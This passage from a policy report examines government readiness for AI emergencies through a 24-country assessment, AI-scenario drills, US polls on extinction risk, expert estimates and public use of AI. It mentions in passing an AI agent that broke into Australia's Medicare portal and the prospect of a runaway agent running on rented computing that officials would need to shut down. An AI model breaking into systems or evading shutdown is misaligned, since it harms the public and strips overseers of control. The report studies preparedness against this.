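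The government has most control over its own defences. Home Affairs has ordered a stocktake, due by March 2027, of weaknesses that AI agents could exploit, according to iTnews' *Gov proposes AI safety regulator*. But the country relies on foreign technology even to defend government systems. In October, agencies took down several websites for urgent repairs after researchers used an OpenAI model to find flaws in a common programming language, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat*. The cybersecurity minister, Tony Burke, now wants the government to use such technology to find weaknesses before others do, which is hard to reconcile with the advice given in May.

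### The unreleased model in Sydney

Services Australia's staff saw OpenAI's email on a Friday afternoon and began testing its claims on the Monday. An engineer in Sydney who found an unknown model late on a Friday would need a faster way to get help. The Signals Directorate would be the obvious place to call. Its experts could quickly examine an intrusion, but they would probably need a foreign developer to identify the model.

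If officials treated the case as a cyber incident, the cybersecurity minister would lead and Home Affairs would coordinate, a clearer division of responsibility than in Washington. It would be harder to tell who was responsible if the model hadn't broken into any system and was only running on a computer that someone had rented under a false name.

Australia may be closer than Britain to having a shutdown power. Its critical infrastructure law lets the government, as a last resort, direct an operator's response to a serious cyber incident. But Grundy and Sadler want a review to make sure the law clearly covers companies that supply computing power for advanced AI. If it did not, officials would have to rely on the cloud company's cooperation.

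Albanese told the public about the Medicare breach two weeks after OpenAI's email, and in the tabled messages staff worried that OpenAI would announce it first. The delay did little harm because the agent's work had ended in June. If a model were still running, other cloud companies would need a warning the same night, and any of them could easily leak the news before the government was ready to speak.

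## How 24 countries compare on readiness

Britain, the United States, China and Australia are among 24 countries that Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed in November 2026 for the World Internet Conference. The sample also includes France, Germany and Italy, which get credit for EU law. The assessment helps show whether the gaps in those jurisdictions are typical. It measures readiness for frontier AI on six dimensions, divided into 22 indicators and then into 130 yes/no questions. The answers come from public information up to 31 August 2026, so they omit almost everything governments announced that autumn, as well as the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, which was still secret. The assessment does not cover military uses of AI.

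Thirteen of the countries are high-income, eight are in the World Bank's upper-middle-income group, and three (Egypt, Ethiopia and India) are poorer. The team chose them to cover a range of income levels and approaches, but also considered how much public information was available. Governments that publish little about AI have probably done less about it, so the world may be less ready than this sample.

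### Grading an emergency plan

Each country gets a grade of S, A, B, C or D for each indicator, with S the highest. Each grade has fixed conditions, and the team gives a country the highest grade whose conditions it meets rather than adding up points. Grades S and A count as "relatively stable arrangements".

The indicator for emergency response asks whether a country has an emergency plan or procedure that covers AI, and whether its agencies have explicit arrangements for coordinating with one another. It then asks whether, since 2024, the country has held an exercise with an AI scenario or handled a real AI incident. The last questions are about reviews after an incident and records of restoring systems. Some combinations show how the rules work:

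| What a country has | Grade |
|---|---|
| A plan that covers AI, and nothing else | C |
| An exercise, but no plan | C |
| A plan and coordination between agencies | B |
| A plan and an exercise | B |
| A plan, coordination and an exercise | A |
| A plan, coordination, an exercise and a post-incident review | S |
| A plan, coordination, a handled incident and a review, but no exercise | S |

A country with a plan that it has never rehearsed or used would therefore get a C, or a B if its agencies had agreed how to coordinate. It could get the top grade without rehearsing the plan if it handled a real incident and reviewed it afterwards. This is reasonable in principle, since a real emergency tests a plan better than a rehearsal does. But the assessment defines incidents broadly, so a country might get the same credit for dealing with a deepfake fraud as for stopping a runaway AI agent.

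The condition about plans is also fairly easy to meet. A plan has to cover AI explicitly, but it doesn't have to name a lead agency or specify who could order a shutdown. China's national plan, which mentions AI security once in a list of things to monitor, might well pass. Britain has well-developed general emergency arrangements, but without a published plan that covers AI it could get no more than a C.

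### Strong institutions, weak reporting

Countries are strongest on institutions, out of the six dimensions. The percentages below are the share of grades in each dimension that were S or A, and the numbers in brackets are the number of countries out of 24.

| Dimension | S or A | Strongest indicator | Weakest indicator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Setting and updating standards (16) | Resources and ability to implement (7) |
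| Monitoring, early warning and response | 44% | Identifying and monitoring risks (16) | Registering AI systems, auditing them and detecting anomalies (6) |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Taking part in international bodies (14) | Cross-border information and joint exercises (7) |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Disclosure and transparency (10) | Reporting incidents and sharing near misses (6) |
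| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Safety research (11) | Control over deployment (5) |
| Accountability and the wider AI industry | 27% | Rules for AI agents (about 8) | Data, supply chains and open models (5) |

Even within the strongest dimension, many more countries have standards than have the money, staff and internal oversight to govern AI. In emergency work, two-thirds of the countries have stable arrangements for monitoring AI risks, but only about 40% have them for responding to an incident and learning from it, 29% for cross-border information and exercises, and 25% for incident reporting.

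The figure for incident reporting probably overstates how many governments would hear about a near miss. To get an A, a country needs a reporting channel, a legal duty to report and a record of handling specific incidents, but its rules don't have to cover near misses. It can even get an S without covering them if officials have responded to incidents listed in public databases. Some of the six countries might therefore have no reporting duty that would have covered OpenAI's warning signs of May and June.

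Of the indicators, control over deployment comes closest to measuring whether a government can shut down an AI system. It covers approval before a system goes into use, required safeguards, and arrangements to suspend or withdraw a system. A grade of A or S requires evidence that an authority has suspended, withdrawn or restricted an AI system since 2024. Only five countries received either grade. Withdrawing a product from sale would count, so even these five might lack the power to order a data centre to switch off a runaway AI agent.

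High-income countries did considerably better overall. The upper-middle-income countries and the three poorer ones were at a similar level, but the poorer ones had larger gaps in testing and accountability. The discussion compares these groups without singling out individual countries. Small differences between the percentages mean little, because each country accounts for about four percentage points on any indicator, and a single EU law can change the answers for three countries at once.

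### What a search of documents can miss

South Korea has the institutions but not the capacity. Its AI Basic Act came into force in January 2026 and it has an AI Safety Institute, both of which earn credit in the assessment. The institute had evaluated 42 models by August, according to Money Today's *Can't verify safety before launch?* (2026), but it had evaluated no Korean model before release, and the country had no procedure for doing so. The assessment includes a question about checks before deployment, but a country can fail it and still get an A for testing if its institutions have published results from attacks on particular models and from tests of complete systems.

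The method can also miss preparations that exist. Britain keeps the results of its capability tests internal, for example, and China has not published its full emergency plan. The assessment doesn't count general cybersecurity rules that don't mention AI, though some would help in an AI incident. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledge that they may have missed some arrangements, warn against reading the results as a ranking, and give no country an overall score.

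All 11 members of the writing group are listed under Chinese institutions or the conference, although the second co-lead is at Cambridge and the contributors include several European researchers, along with companies such as Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. The conference has its headquarters in Beijing, according to China Daily (2025), and one of its founders is CNCERT, which helped write China's AI Safety Governance Framework. China's premier, Li Qiang, gave the keynote at the conference's November summit and called for people to stay in control of intelligent machines (The Standard, *Premier Li urges 'people-centric' AI at Wuzhen summit amid tech breakthroughs*, 2026). Zeng is also dean of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (China Daily, 2025), which has produced a safety benchmark. Countries get credit for such benchmarks under one of the indicators.

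None of this shows that the grades favour China. The conditions for each grade are public, so other researchers can repeat the work, and the team did not rank the countries, as it probably would have if it wanted to flatter its own. Any bias is more likely to be in the choice of questions. Countries get better grades on several of them for requiring AI systems to be registered or filed, which China already does. No question covers legal protection for employees who report a danger. California has such protection, and China might do poorly if it were included.

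### Indices that measure something else

"AI preparedness" often means readiness to profit from AI. In December 2025 Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, said China ranked "number one" in AI preparedness among emerging economies, citing an internal assessment. China Daily, which reported her remarks, does not explain how the fund measured this, but her other remarks were about innovation and market forces. A country with fast networks and skilled workers can be very well prepared in this sense and still have no emergency contact for when an AI agent escapes. Rapid adoption may increase the need for an emergency plan, because more hospitals and banks would depend on the technology.

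Other indices measure how well countries govern AI, which is closer to the subject. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives equal weight to five dimensions and scores countries on government policy, the work of civil society groups, and the conditions that make good governance possible. It deducts points for AI systems that pose unacceptable risks. Like Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, it relies on public evidence wherever possible and can miss informal arrangements. Including civil society is useful because campaigners and journalists often find harms that officials have overlooked. But a good score for responsible governance is not evidence that a government has rehearsed for an emergency.

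*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) maps the rules of 19 governments and the EU, leaving out the United States and China. Thirteen of its countries are also in the 24-country sample, so it could serve as an independent check on the findings about laws. It uses a composite score only to check its choice of jurisdictions. The score combines factors such as economic weight, defence and computing infrastructure, so a country could score well without any plan for AI incidents.

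Some indices rank countries. In July 2026 a research centre linked to Fudan University in Shanghai published an AI governance index that put China second, behind the United States, according to China Daily's *Report ranks nation second after US* (2026). A single rank would be a poor guide for an emergency planner, who needs to know which particular arrangement is missing.

### Exercises outside the five jurisdictions

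Several other governments have rehearsed cyberattacks that involve AI. In October 2024 Singapore ran a two-day drill for 19 national response teams from South-East Asia and its partner countries. According to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *19th Iteration of ASEAN Cyber Emergency Response Team (CERT) Incident Response Drill* (2024), the teams dealt with malware developed with AI and phishing messages written by AI. They also discussed their responses in a tabletop exercise.

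APCERT, the network of computer emergency teams in Asia and the Pacific, then organised a larger drill on 29 July 2025. Its theme was ransomware and generative AI, and teams from 18 economies took part, according to Taiwan's response team, TWCERT/CC (2025). Seven of those economies are in the 24-country sample: Australia, China, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Thailand.

The number of countries with stable arrangements for cross-border information and exercises is also seven. They may not be the same seven, because a high grade also requires an agreement to share information about AI or a joint notice with another country. But Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh list APCERT's reports among their sources, and under their rules the same drill can count towards both this indicator and the emergency response indicator. A few hours of practice against ransomware could therefore improve both of a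 country's grades.

The organisers have since moved on to other subjects. Singapore's October 2025 drill was about network devices, according to the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *CERTs from ASEAN Member States Gather in Singapore for the First Time* (2025). APCERT's August 2026 drill took place six weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, but it was about remote-management software, and TWCERT/CC's account (2026) mentions no AI scenario. Countries still get credit for the earlier drills because the assessment counts everything since January 2024. AI agents have become far more capable since then, so an exercise from 2024 is weak evidence of readiness for the agents of 2026.

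South Korea has also held drills at home. Its national civil defence exercise of August 2025 included phishing emails generated by AI, according to The Korea Times' *Gov't conducts integrated cybersecurity drills* (2025). A year later KEPCO KDN, an energy technology company, practised for AI hacking and drone attacks on infrastructure, according to the OECD's *KEPCO KDN Conducts National Drill* (2026), a summary written by AI. The government also plans an emergency framework for AI cyber threats, centred on the president's National Security Office. Digital Today's *Government launches public-private response system for hacker-grade AI cyber threats* reports that officials had already checked 88 newly disclosed software vulnerabilities, found two that affected the country, and asked security chiefs at 28,000 companies to prepare.

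None of the published descriptions of these drills mentions an AI agent acting outside human direction. Japan may have come closer to practising for that in an exercise that doesn't mention AI. The Japan News' *1st Public-Private Sector Exercise Against Cyberattacks to Be Held* (2025) describes a tabletop exercise planned for that December, in which a blackout of unknown cause hits Tokyo and then stops water supplies, phone services and trains. Officials facing a runaway agent would also have to act before they knew the cause. Under the assessment's rules, Japan would get no credit for this exercise, although it would get credit for a drill about phishing emails written by AI.

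In November 2026, after a wave of data breaches, Japan announced a 10 billion yen ($63 million) package that includes a "cyber rescue team" to help companies in the first stage of an attack (Associated Press, *Japan announces emergency cybersecurity package following a wave of attacks*, 2026). The package came too late to be included in the assessment, but it would add people who could respond to attacks, which few of the measures in the 24 countries seem to do.

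Canada and Japan will probably take part in frontier AI exercises that finance ministers from the G7 group of rich democracies approved in October 2026. The Indian Express' *G7 to launch exercises to guard against AI cyber attacks* reports that finance ministries and central banks, perhaps with private banks, will test their existing procedures against AI-driven cyberattacks and then revise their manuals. A bank regulator who took part would know whom to call in the other six countries. The plan covers only the financial system, so a hospital or a cloud company would still depend on whatever its own government had arranged.

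## What the public and the experts fear

Most of the 24 countries in that assessment lack stable arrangements for hearing about AI incidents. In September 2026, large majorities of American adults told pollsters they were worried about serious harm from AI, including the end of humanity. The common complaint that the public in these countries has not noticed the danger either is therefore plainly wrong about the United States. It is harder to say how much Americans know about the danger, how their fears compare with those of experts, and whether politicians have to take notice.

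### The September polls

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and his colleague Evan Hubinger publicly backed his warning about human extinction, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Several pollsters were conducting surveys within days.

Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate risk, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk.

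CBS News and YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and an even larger share worried that people would use the models to harm others, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026).

Reuters and Ipsos asked 1,277 adults about AI companies in a poll that ended on 20 September. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% worried that the companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society. In the same poll, 55% said slowing AI development would be a good thing, and 13% said it would be a bad thing.

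Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, also reported 73%, but this was the share who were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. It found that 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. When made to choose, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% about autonomous AI agents doing so. Fear of misuse was more common than fear of loss of control, as in the CBS poll.

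### How the wording moves the answers

News reports usually gave the largest combined total. In the Politico poll, 26% of respondents chose moderate risk and 37% chose a stronger answer. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) combined the two groups and reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of moderate risk.

Separating the strongest answers from the milder ones makes the polls easier to compare. The table adds two earlier polls and a later one. YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 adults in April 2023 how concerned they were that AI would end the human race. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo News, which asked 1,770 adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) covers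 an October 2026 poll that asked about "high risk".

| Poll | Strongest answers only | Including milder answers |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2023 | 19% very concerned | 46% at least somewhat concerned |
| Yahoo News/YouGov, October 2025 | – | 53% somewhat or very likely |
| Politico, September 2026 | 37% significant risk or almost certain | 63% at least a moderate risk |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 38% very concerned | 73% at least somewhat concerned |
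| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, October 2026 | 33% high risk | – |

In the three polls of autumn 2026, between a third and two-fifths of Americans gave one of the strongest answers. The large majorities appear only when milder answers are counted too, and some of the people who gave those may hardly think about the subject between polls.

Small changes in phrasing seem to affect poll results less than the choice of answers offered. After its first poll in 2023, YouGov suspected that its question assumed AI could end humanity, and that an earlier question about pausing AI had put people in a gloomy mood. It changed the questionnaire and got almost identical results, with 46% again at least somewhat concerned.

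In March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% were concerned. Five months earlier, 53% had told the same firm that AI was likely to destroy humanity. AI is a technology, so to be consistent, anyone who thinks AI is likely to destroy humanity should also be concerned about a technology doing so. Part of the gap may be because YouGov asked about concern in one poll and likelihood in the other. The word "AI" probably also brings to mind films and recent headlines.

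Answers about policy depend just as much on how the question is worded. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose pausing and 31% chose continuing. Quinnipiac offered four options, and 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In the CBS poll, very few people wanted to stop AI completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. Yet when Reuters and Ipsos asked people to choose, 73% said safe and responsible development was more important than staying ahead of the world, and 23% said the opposite. Someone could honestly give all of these answers, and politicians can cite a majority in favor of either slowing down or racing.

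### Whether the summer's events explain the rise

YouGov's question about the end of the human race goes back the furthest. The share of adults who were concerned fell from 46% in April 2023 to 43% that November, when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults. In September 2026, YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reported that concern among liberals had risen from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while concern among conservatives had hardly changed, from 45% to 44%.

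The Hugging Face breach and the resignations do not seem to explain the rise by themselves, since conservatives had access to the same news and did not become more worried. Part of the explanation is probably political. A Republican president promotes fast AI development and has called the warnings a "hoax", which gives his opponents a reason to take them more seriously and his supporters a reason not to. Other polls also show a gap between the parties. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious in the Economist/YouGov poll of 18 to 21 September.

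Much of the worry also predates the summer. Nine months before the breach, the Yahoo News poll found that a majority thought AI was likely to destroy humanity. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that concern has grown over the years and was still rising among young adults. Pew did that survey in late June, before Hugging Face or the Australian government had disclosed anything.

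The few polls that tracked opinion over the summer mostly show little change. The share of Americans telling Reuters and Ipsos that AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since the question was first asked in March. The margin of error was three points, so the rise could be chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. YouGov, however, described concerns in September as rising quickly. To settle whether fear rose over the summer, a pollster would need to have asked the same question about catastrophe just before July and again after the resignations.

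Most Americans had at least heard about the debate. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69% said they had kept up with reports of leading AI developers asking for slower progress and closer supervision.

The worry does not seem to have faded quickly afterwards. The ABC poll of 2,545 adults, conducted from 9 to 13 October, found that 57% considered AI bad for society. More respondents saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems (73%) or eliminating many jobs (65%) than of it causing human extinction (33%).

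### What AI researchers expect

The largest surveys of AI researchers come from AI Impacts, a research group that has run them since 2016. The latest dates from December 2024, but the results appeared only in September 2026. Portfolio's Hungarian account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), reports that researchers gave a median estimate of 10% and a mean of 18.3% for the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

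The median doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but part of this apparent rise in fear comes from researchers answering in round numbers. Across three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of researchers answered 10% or more. If a few of them had answered 5% instead, the median would have fallen below 10%. The mean rose much less, from 16.2% in 2023.

The survey is also less representative than its size suggests. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at leading AI venues, and about 10% replied. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less. AI Impacts' *FAQ* defends the method against earlier criticism, but the survey answers are two years old and can't show how researchers reacted to the summer of 2026. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) gives some indication.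 It reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. That is close to the 55% of the public who told Reuters and Ipsos that a slowdown would be good.

The best-known numbers come from individuals. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several, along with the conditions attached to them, which news reports often omit. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) adds Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work underlies modern AI. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* adds Neel Nanda.

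| Who | Estimate | Outcome | Period and conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Above 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" | AI kills everyone | Within a decade |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | At least 10% | Extinction | None given |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None given |
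| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| AI Impacts survey, 2024 | 10% (median) | Extinction or permanent, severe loss of power | None given |

Williams and Hubinger may disagree less than their numbers suggest, because Williams assumed nobody would regulate AI or coordinate a slowdown. Hinton also said nobody knows how to estimate the chance. Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, gave no number but saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

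People who volunteer such estimates are not typical of the field. Nanda and Irving gave theirs in interviews by Palisade Research, a non-profit that found its interviewees through its own contacts and admits that members of safety teams are overrepresented among them. Another interviewee, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her.

Experts also see considerable danger short of extinction. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 international experts rated 24 risks over three rounds. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. With practical countermeasures, the number fell to five, including weapons and cyberattacks. A financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as a catastrophe.

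Other experts reject the fears. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human survival. He doubts that language models can lead to human-level intelligence, and expects engineers to make more capable systems safe as they build them. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider estimates of extinction risk too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no past cases of extinction by AI to count and no accepted theory to calculate from. They still favour making society more resilient, which is much of what preparedness involves.

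Experts are more optimistic than the public about AI in general. In 2024 surveys that Pew published in April 2025, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. About half of the public were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 15% of the experts. The questions were not about catastrophe, but the answers make it hard to argue that the public is complacent and the experts are alarmed.

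### Why a worry is not a probability

How concerned people say they are in a poll depends on how likely they think an event is, how bad they think it would be, and how much it is on their minds. Someone can be very concerned about a house fire while putting the chance of one this year well below 1%. Another person might put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20% but feel little concern because it seems far away. Although 73% of Americans are concerned about human survival and the median researcher puts the risk at 10%, these figures do not show which group is more pessimistic.

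Poll questions about likelihood are closer to what the researchers estimated, but the answers are still hard to compare. In the Yahoo News poll, 53% called the destruction of humanity somewhat or very likely, while 26% of the researchers put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of power at 25% or more. If "somewhat likely" means close to even odds, the public is much more pessimistic than the researchers. But many people who chose that answer might say 10% if a pollster asked for a number.

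It helps to ask about worry and likelihood separately, as Rethink Priorities (2023) did in an April 2023 poll of 2,444 Americans, which also specified periods of 10 and 50 years. The Forecasting Research Institute asks experts, experienced forecasters and the public for specific predictions about AI, then tracks their accuracy. In late spring 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe that would kill at least a tenth of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a *Bloomberg* article. The article concludes that AI will probably not kill everyone but that the odds are worryingly high. A good record on ordinary predictions is only weak evidence of skill at predicting a catastrophe that has never happened.

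### How views shift with argument

On 11 March 2026, about 180 people came to a public talk at Harvard by Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then interviewed him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience answered the same questions before and after the event. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) could match both sets of answers for 89 people.

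The main question was almost the one that AI Impacts puts to researchers, except that people had to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges. The median answer moved from 40–60% before the event to 60–80% after it, and the average rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people did not change their answer, and of the 35 who did, 29 moved up. How much people moved depended on how familiar they already were with the arguments:

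| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The groups had started with similar estimates, so the newcomers were not catching up with better-informed people. They may have heard strong arguments for the first time or not known the best replies. The newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. A talk by a sceptic such as LeCun might have moved them just as far in the other direction, but the study did not include one. The fall among experts comes from only two people.

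The audience had chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before Soares spoke, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Soares was also an author of the study, and people gave their second answers straight after hearing him, when they may have felt some pressure to agree.

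The result therefore cannot show what Americans would think if they knew more. But it suggests that people who have heard little about the subject can change their minds within an hour or so. If many of the people who gave milder answers in September have also heard little about it, a winter with little AI news or a reassuring president could lower the numbers again.

### Outside the United States

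Americans are among the most worried people in the world about AI, so polls of Americans are a poor guide to opinion in other countries. In the spring of 2025, Pew asked people in 25 countries how they felt about the growing use of AI in daily life. Half of adults in the United States and in Italy were more concerned than excited, but only 16% were in South Korea. South Koreans may be calmer because they know the technology well, or because they trust the firms that make it. Pew asked about daily life, so the results don't measure how many respondents fear a catastrophe.

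In early 2024, University of Queensland researchers found that about eight in ten Australians agreed that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority, somewhat more than the 70% of American voters who agreed in 2023. The Australian finding came two years before an AI agent broke into the Medicare portal. Such a statement is easy to agree with, though, because agreeing doesn't require anyone to give anything up.

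### Trust in government to manage AI

Many Americans who want the government to act on AI doubt that it will act well. In a CBS News/YouGov poll of 2,064 adults from 13 to 15 May 2026, two-thirds thought government policy would probably or certainly not ensure that people used AI appropriately. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports that majorities in every age group held this view, while Republicans were divided. In October, two-thirds of the public, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

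In the Quinnipiac poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Voluntary promises like those in the White House Accord therefore offer the public little reassurance, however well the companies keep them.

Doubts about the government are not universal. In Pew's 25-country survey, about nine in ten Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. This may be because Indians have more confidence in their government generally, since India's AI rules are not unusually strict.

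Low trust could matter in an emergency if people ignored official instructions about a runaway AI system. The polls don't measure whether they would, and someone who expects little from AI policy might still obey an emergency alert on their phone, as people do for storms.

### Awareness, knowledge and political priority

Americans are aware of the danger and say it worries them. How well they understand it is much harder to assess because pollsters rarely test it. Sixty-nine percent said they had followed the news about a slowdown, but people can do that without understanding how an AI system could escape control. In the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), a Minnesota truck driver explained the fear by recalling the film *Terminator*, in which robots kill everybody. The Hugging Face breach looked nothing like that, and a public that expects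 robots might not see the purpose of a law on reporting near misses.

The main poll questions did not cover whether people knew what their government had prepared or who could order an AI system to shut down. People would probably have answered poorly, since even officials in several countries could not say with confidence who could give that order.

The political priority people give AI lags most clearly behind their concern about it. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, and about eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority. However, respondents rated each goal separately, and about as many gave protecting workers the same rating. They did not have to rank AI against prices or health care, as voters do in practice.

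Voters also had no obvious way to act on the worry. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, and 49% said the same in the ABC poll by mid-October. A party gains little from a fear that voters don't expect it to address. AI did become a campaign issue before the midterm elections of 3 November, and some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the administration, but iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra* describes races in which data centres were a major subject. A data centre is easier to campaign on than an incident hotline, because people can see and hear it and a local politician can promise to stop it.

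Voters could quickly come to care more about AI. Analysts at The Argument, an American magazine, compare the issue with abortion. Polls gave little warning of how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade*, the ruling that had protected abortion rights, would hurt Republicans in 2022, because losing those rights was still hypothetical when pollsters asked about it. One of the analysts worries that only a crisis would make voters care as much about AI. Governments would then be under pressure to write emergency plans when they already needed to use them.

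## Whether everyday use of AI crowds out worry and planning

Many Americans say they fear AI, yet they use it more every year. Perhaps daily use reduces this fear, so that people who get good help from a chatbot stop asking for protection and governments feel no pressure to plan. There is some weak evidence that use reduces worry, but very little that a lack of worry holds back planning.

### How many people use AI

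OpenAI counted 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, about one person in seven worldwide. Less than a year earlier, Bengio and colleagues had put the total for all leading AI systems at 700 million or more a week. The two counts used different methods, so comparing them gives only a rough idea of growth.

Surveys that repeat the same question are a better guide. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) covers nine countries, including the United States, Britain, France and Japan. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) reports that 18,921 people took part in August and September. In the six countries with earlier results, the share of people who used generative AI at least once a week rose from 34% to 51% in a year. Daily use rose from 7% in 2024 to 28%.

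Companies have been slower to adopt AI. In July 2026, 22% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used it. Each firm counts equally in that figure, whatever its size, so it does not show how many people use AI at work. In a Quinnipiac poll that spring, 32% of employed Americans said they used AI at work, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*.

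Use is much lower in many poorer countries. Gallup and Microsoft surveyed 37 countries and found that 79% of people in Singapore had used AI, compared with 3% in Malawi, where only 12% had heard of it, according to Crónica's *Estudio global revela optimismo hacia la IA* (2026). In the median country, 57% had never tried it.

Some of this use is not by choice. Seven in ten people in the Reuters Institute survey had come across AI during the previous week in services they used for other reasons, most often search engines. Someone who reads an AI summary above the search results has used AI, perhaps without wanting to.

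### Using AI, liking it and approving of it

A person can use AI every day, be satisfied with it and still think it is bad for society. Similarly, many drivers depend on their cars but would like fewer cars on the road. Pollsters ask about these attitudes separately and get different answers.

Satisfaction is fairly high among people who use AI for a particular purpose. ECO reports that 72% of those who get news from AI say they trust the answers. Approval of the technology as a whole is lower. YouGov's *English-speaking Western countries more negative about AI than Western Europeans* found that 25% of Britons and Americans had a favourable view of AI, while 38–39% had an unfavourable one. Spaniards were more favourable, with 37% positive and 21% negative.

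The gap also appears in a study of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, described in the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. BusinessWorld's *Emerging economies lead the way in AI trust, survey shows* reports that two-thirds of them used AI regularly and 83% expected it to bring a wide range of benefits, but 58% considered it untrustworthy. The share who considered it untrustworthy was higher than in a similar study from before ChatGPT's release in 2022.

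Many people enjoy AI and fear it at the same time, though the common complaint treats these feelings as opposites. *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds* (Cave) reports that in the Gallup survey, an average of 72% felt curious, happy or excited about AI and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Those shares add up to 113%, so on average at least 13% of people must have reported both. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) also found almost equal numbers excited and nervous, and says they are often the same people.

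### Whether users worry less

In almost every country Gallup surveyed, the most frequent users of AI were the least worried about it. In the United States, 68% of daily users were worried, compared with 80% of less frequent users and 74% of people who had never used AI.

The differences are also modest. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people in each country and 23% of Americans use AI daily, so the figure for daily users is probably based on about 230 people. The six-point gap between daily users and people who had never used AI could be due to chance, though the 12-point gap between daily and occasional users probably isn't. Even if use does reduce worry and every American became a daily user, about two-thirds would still be worried.

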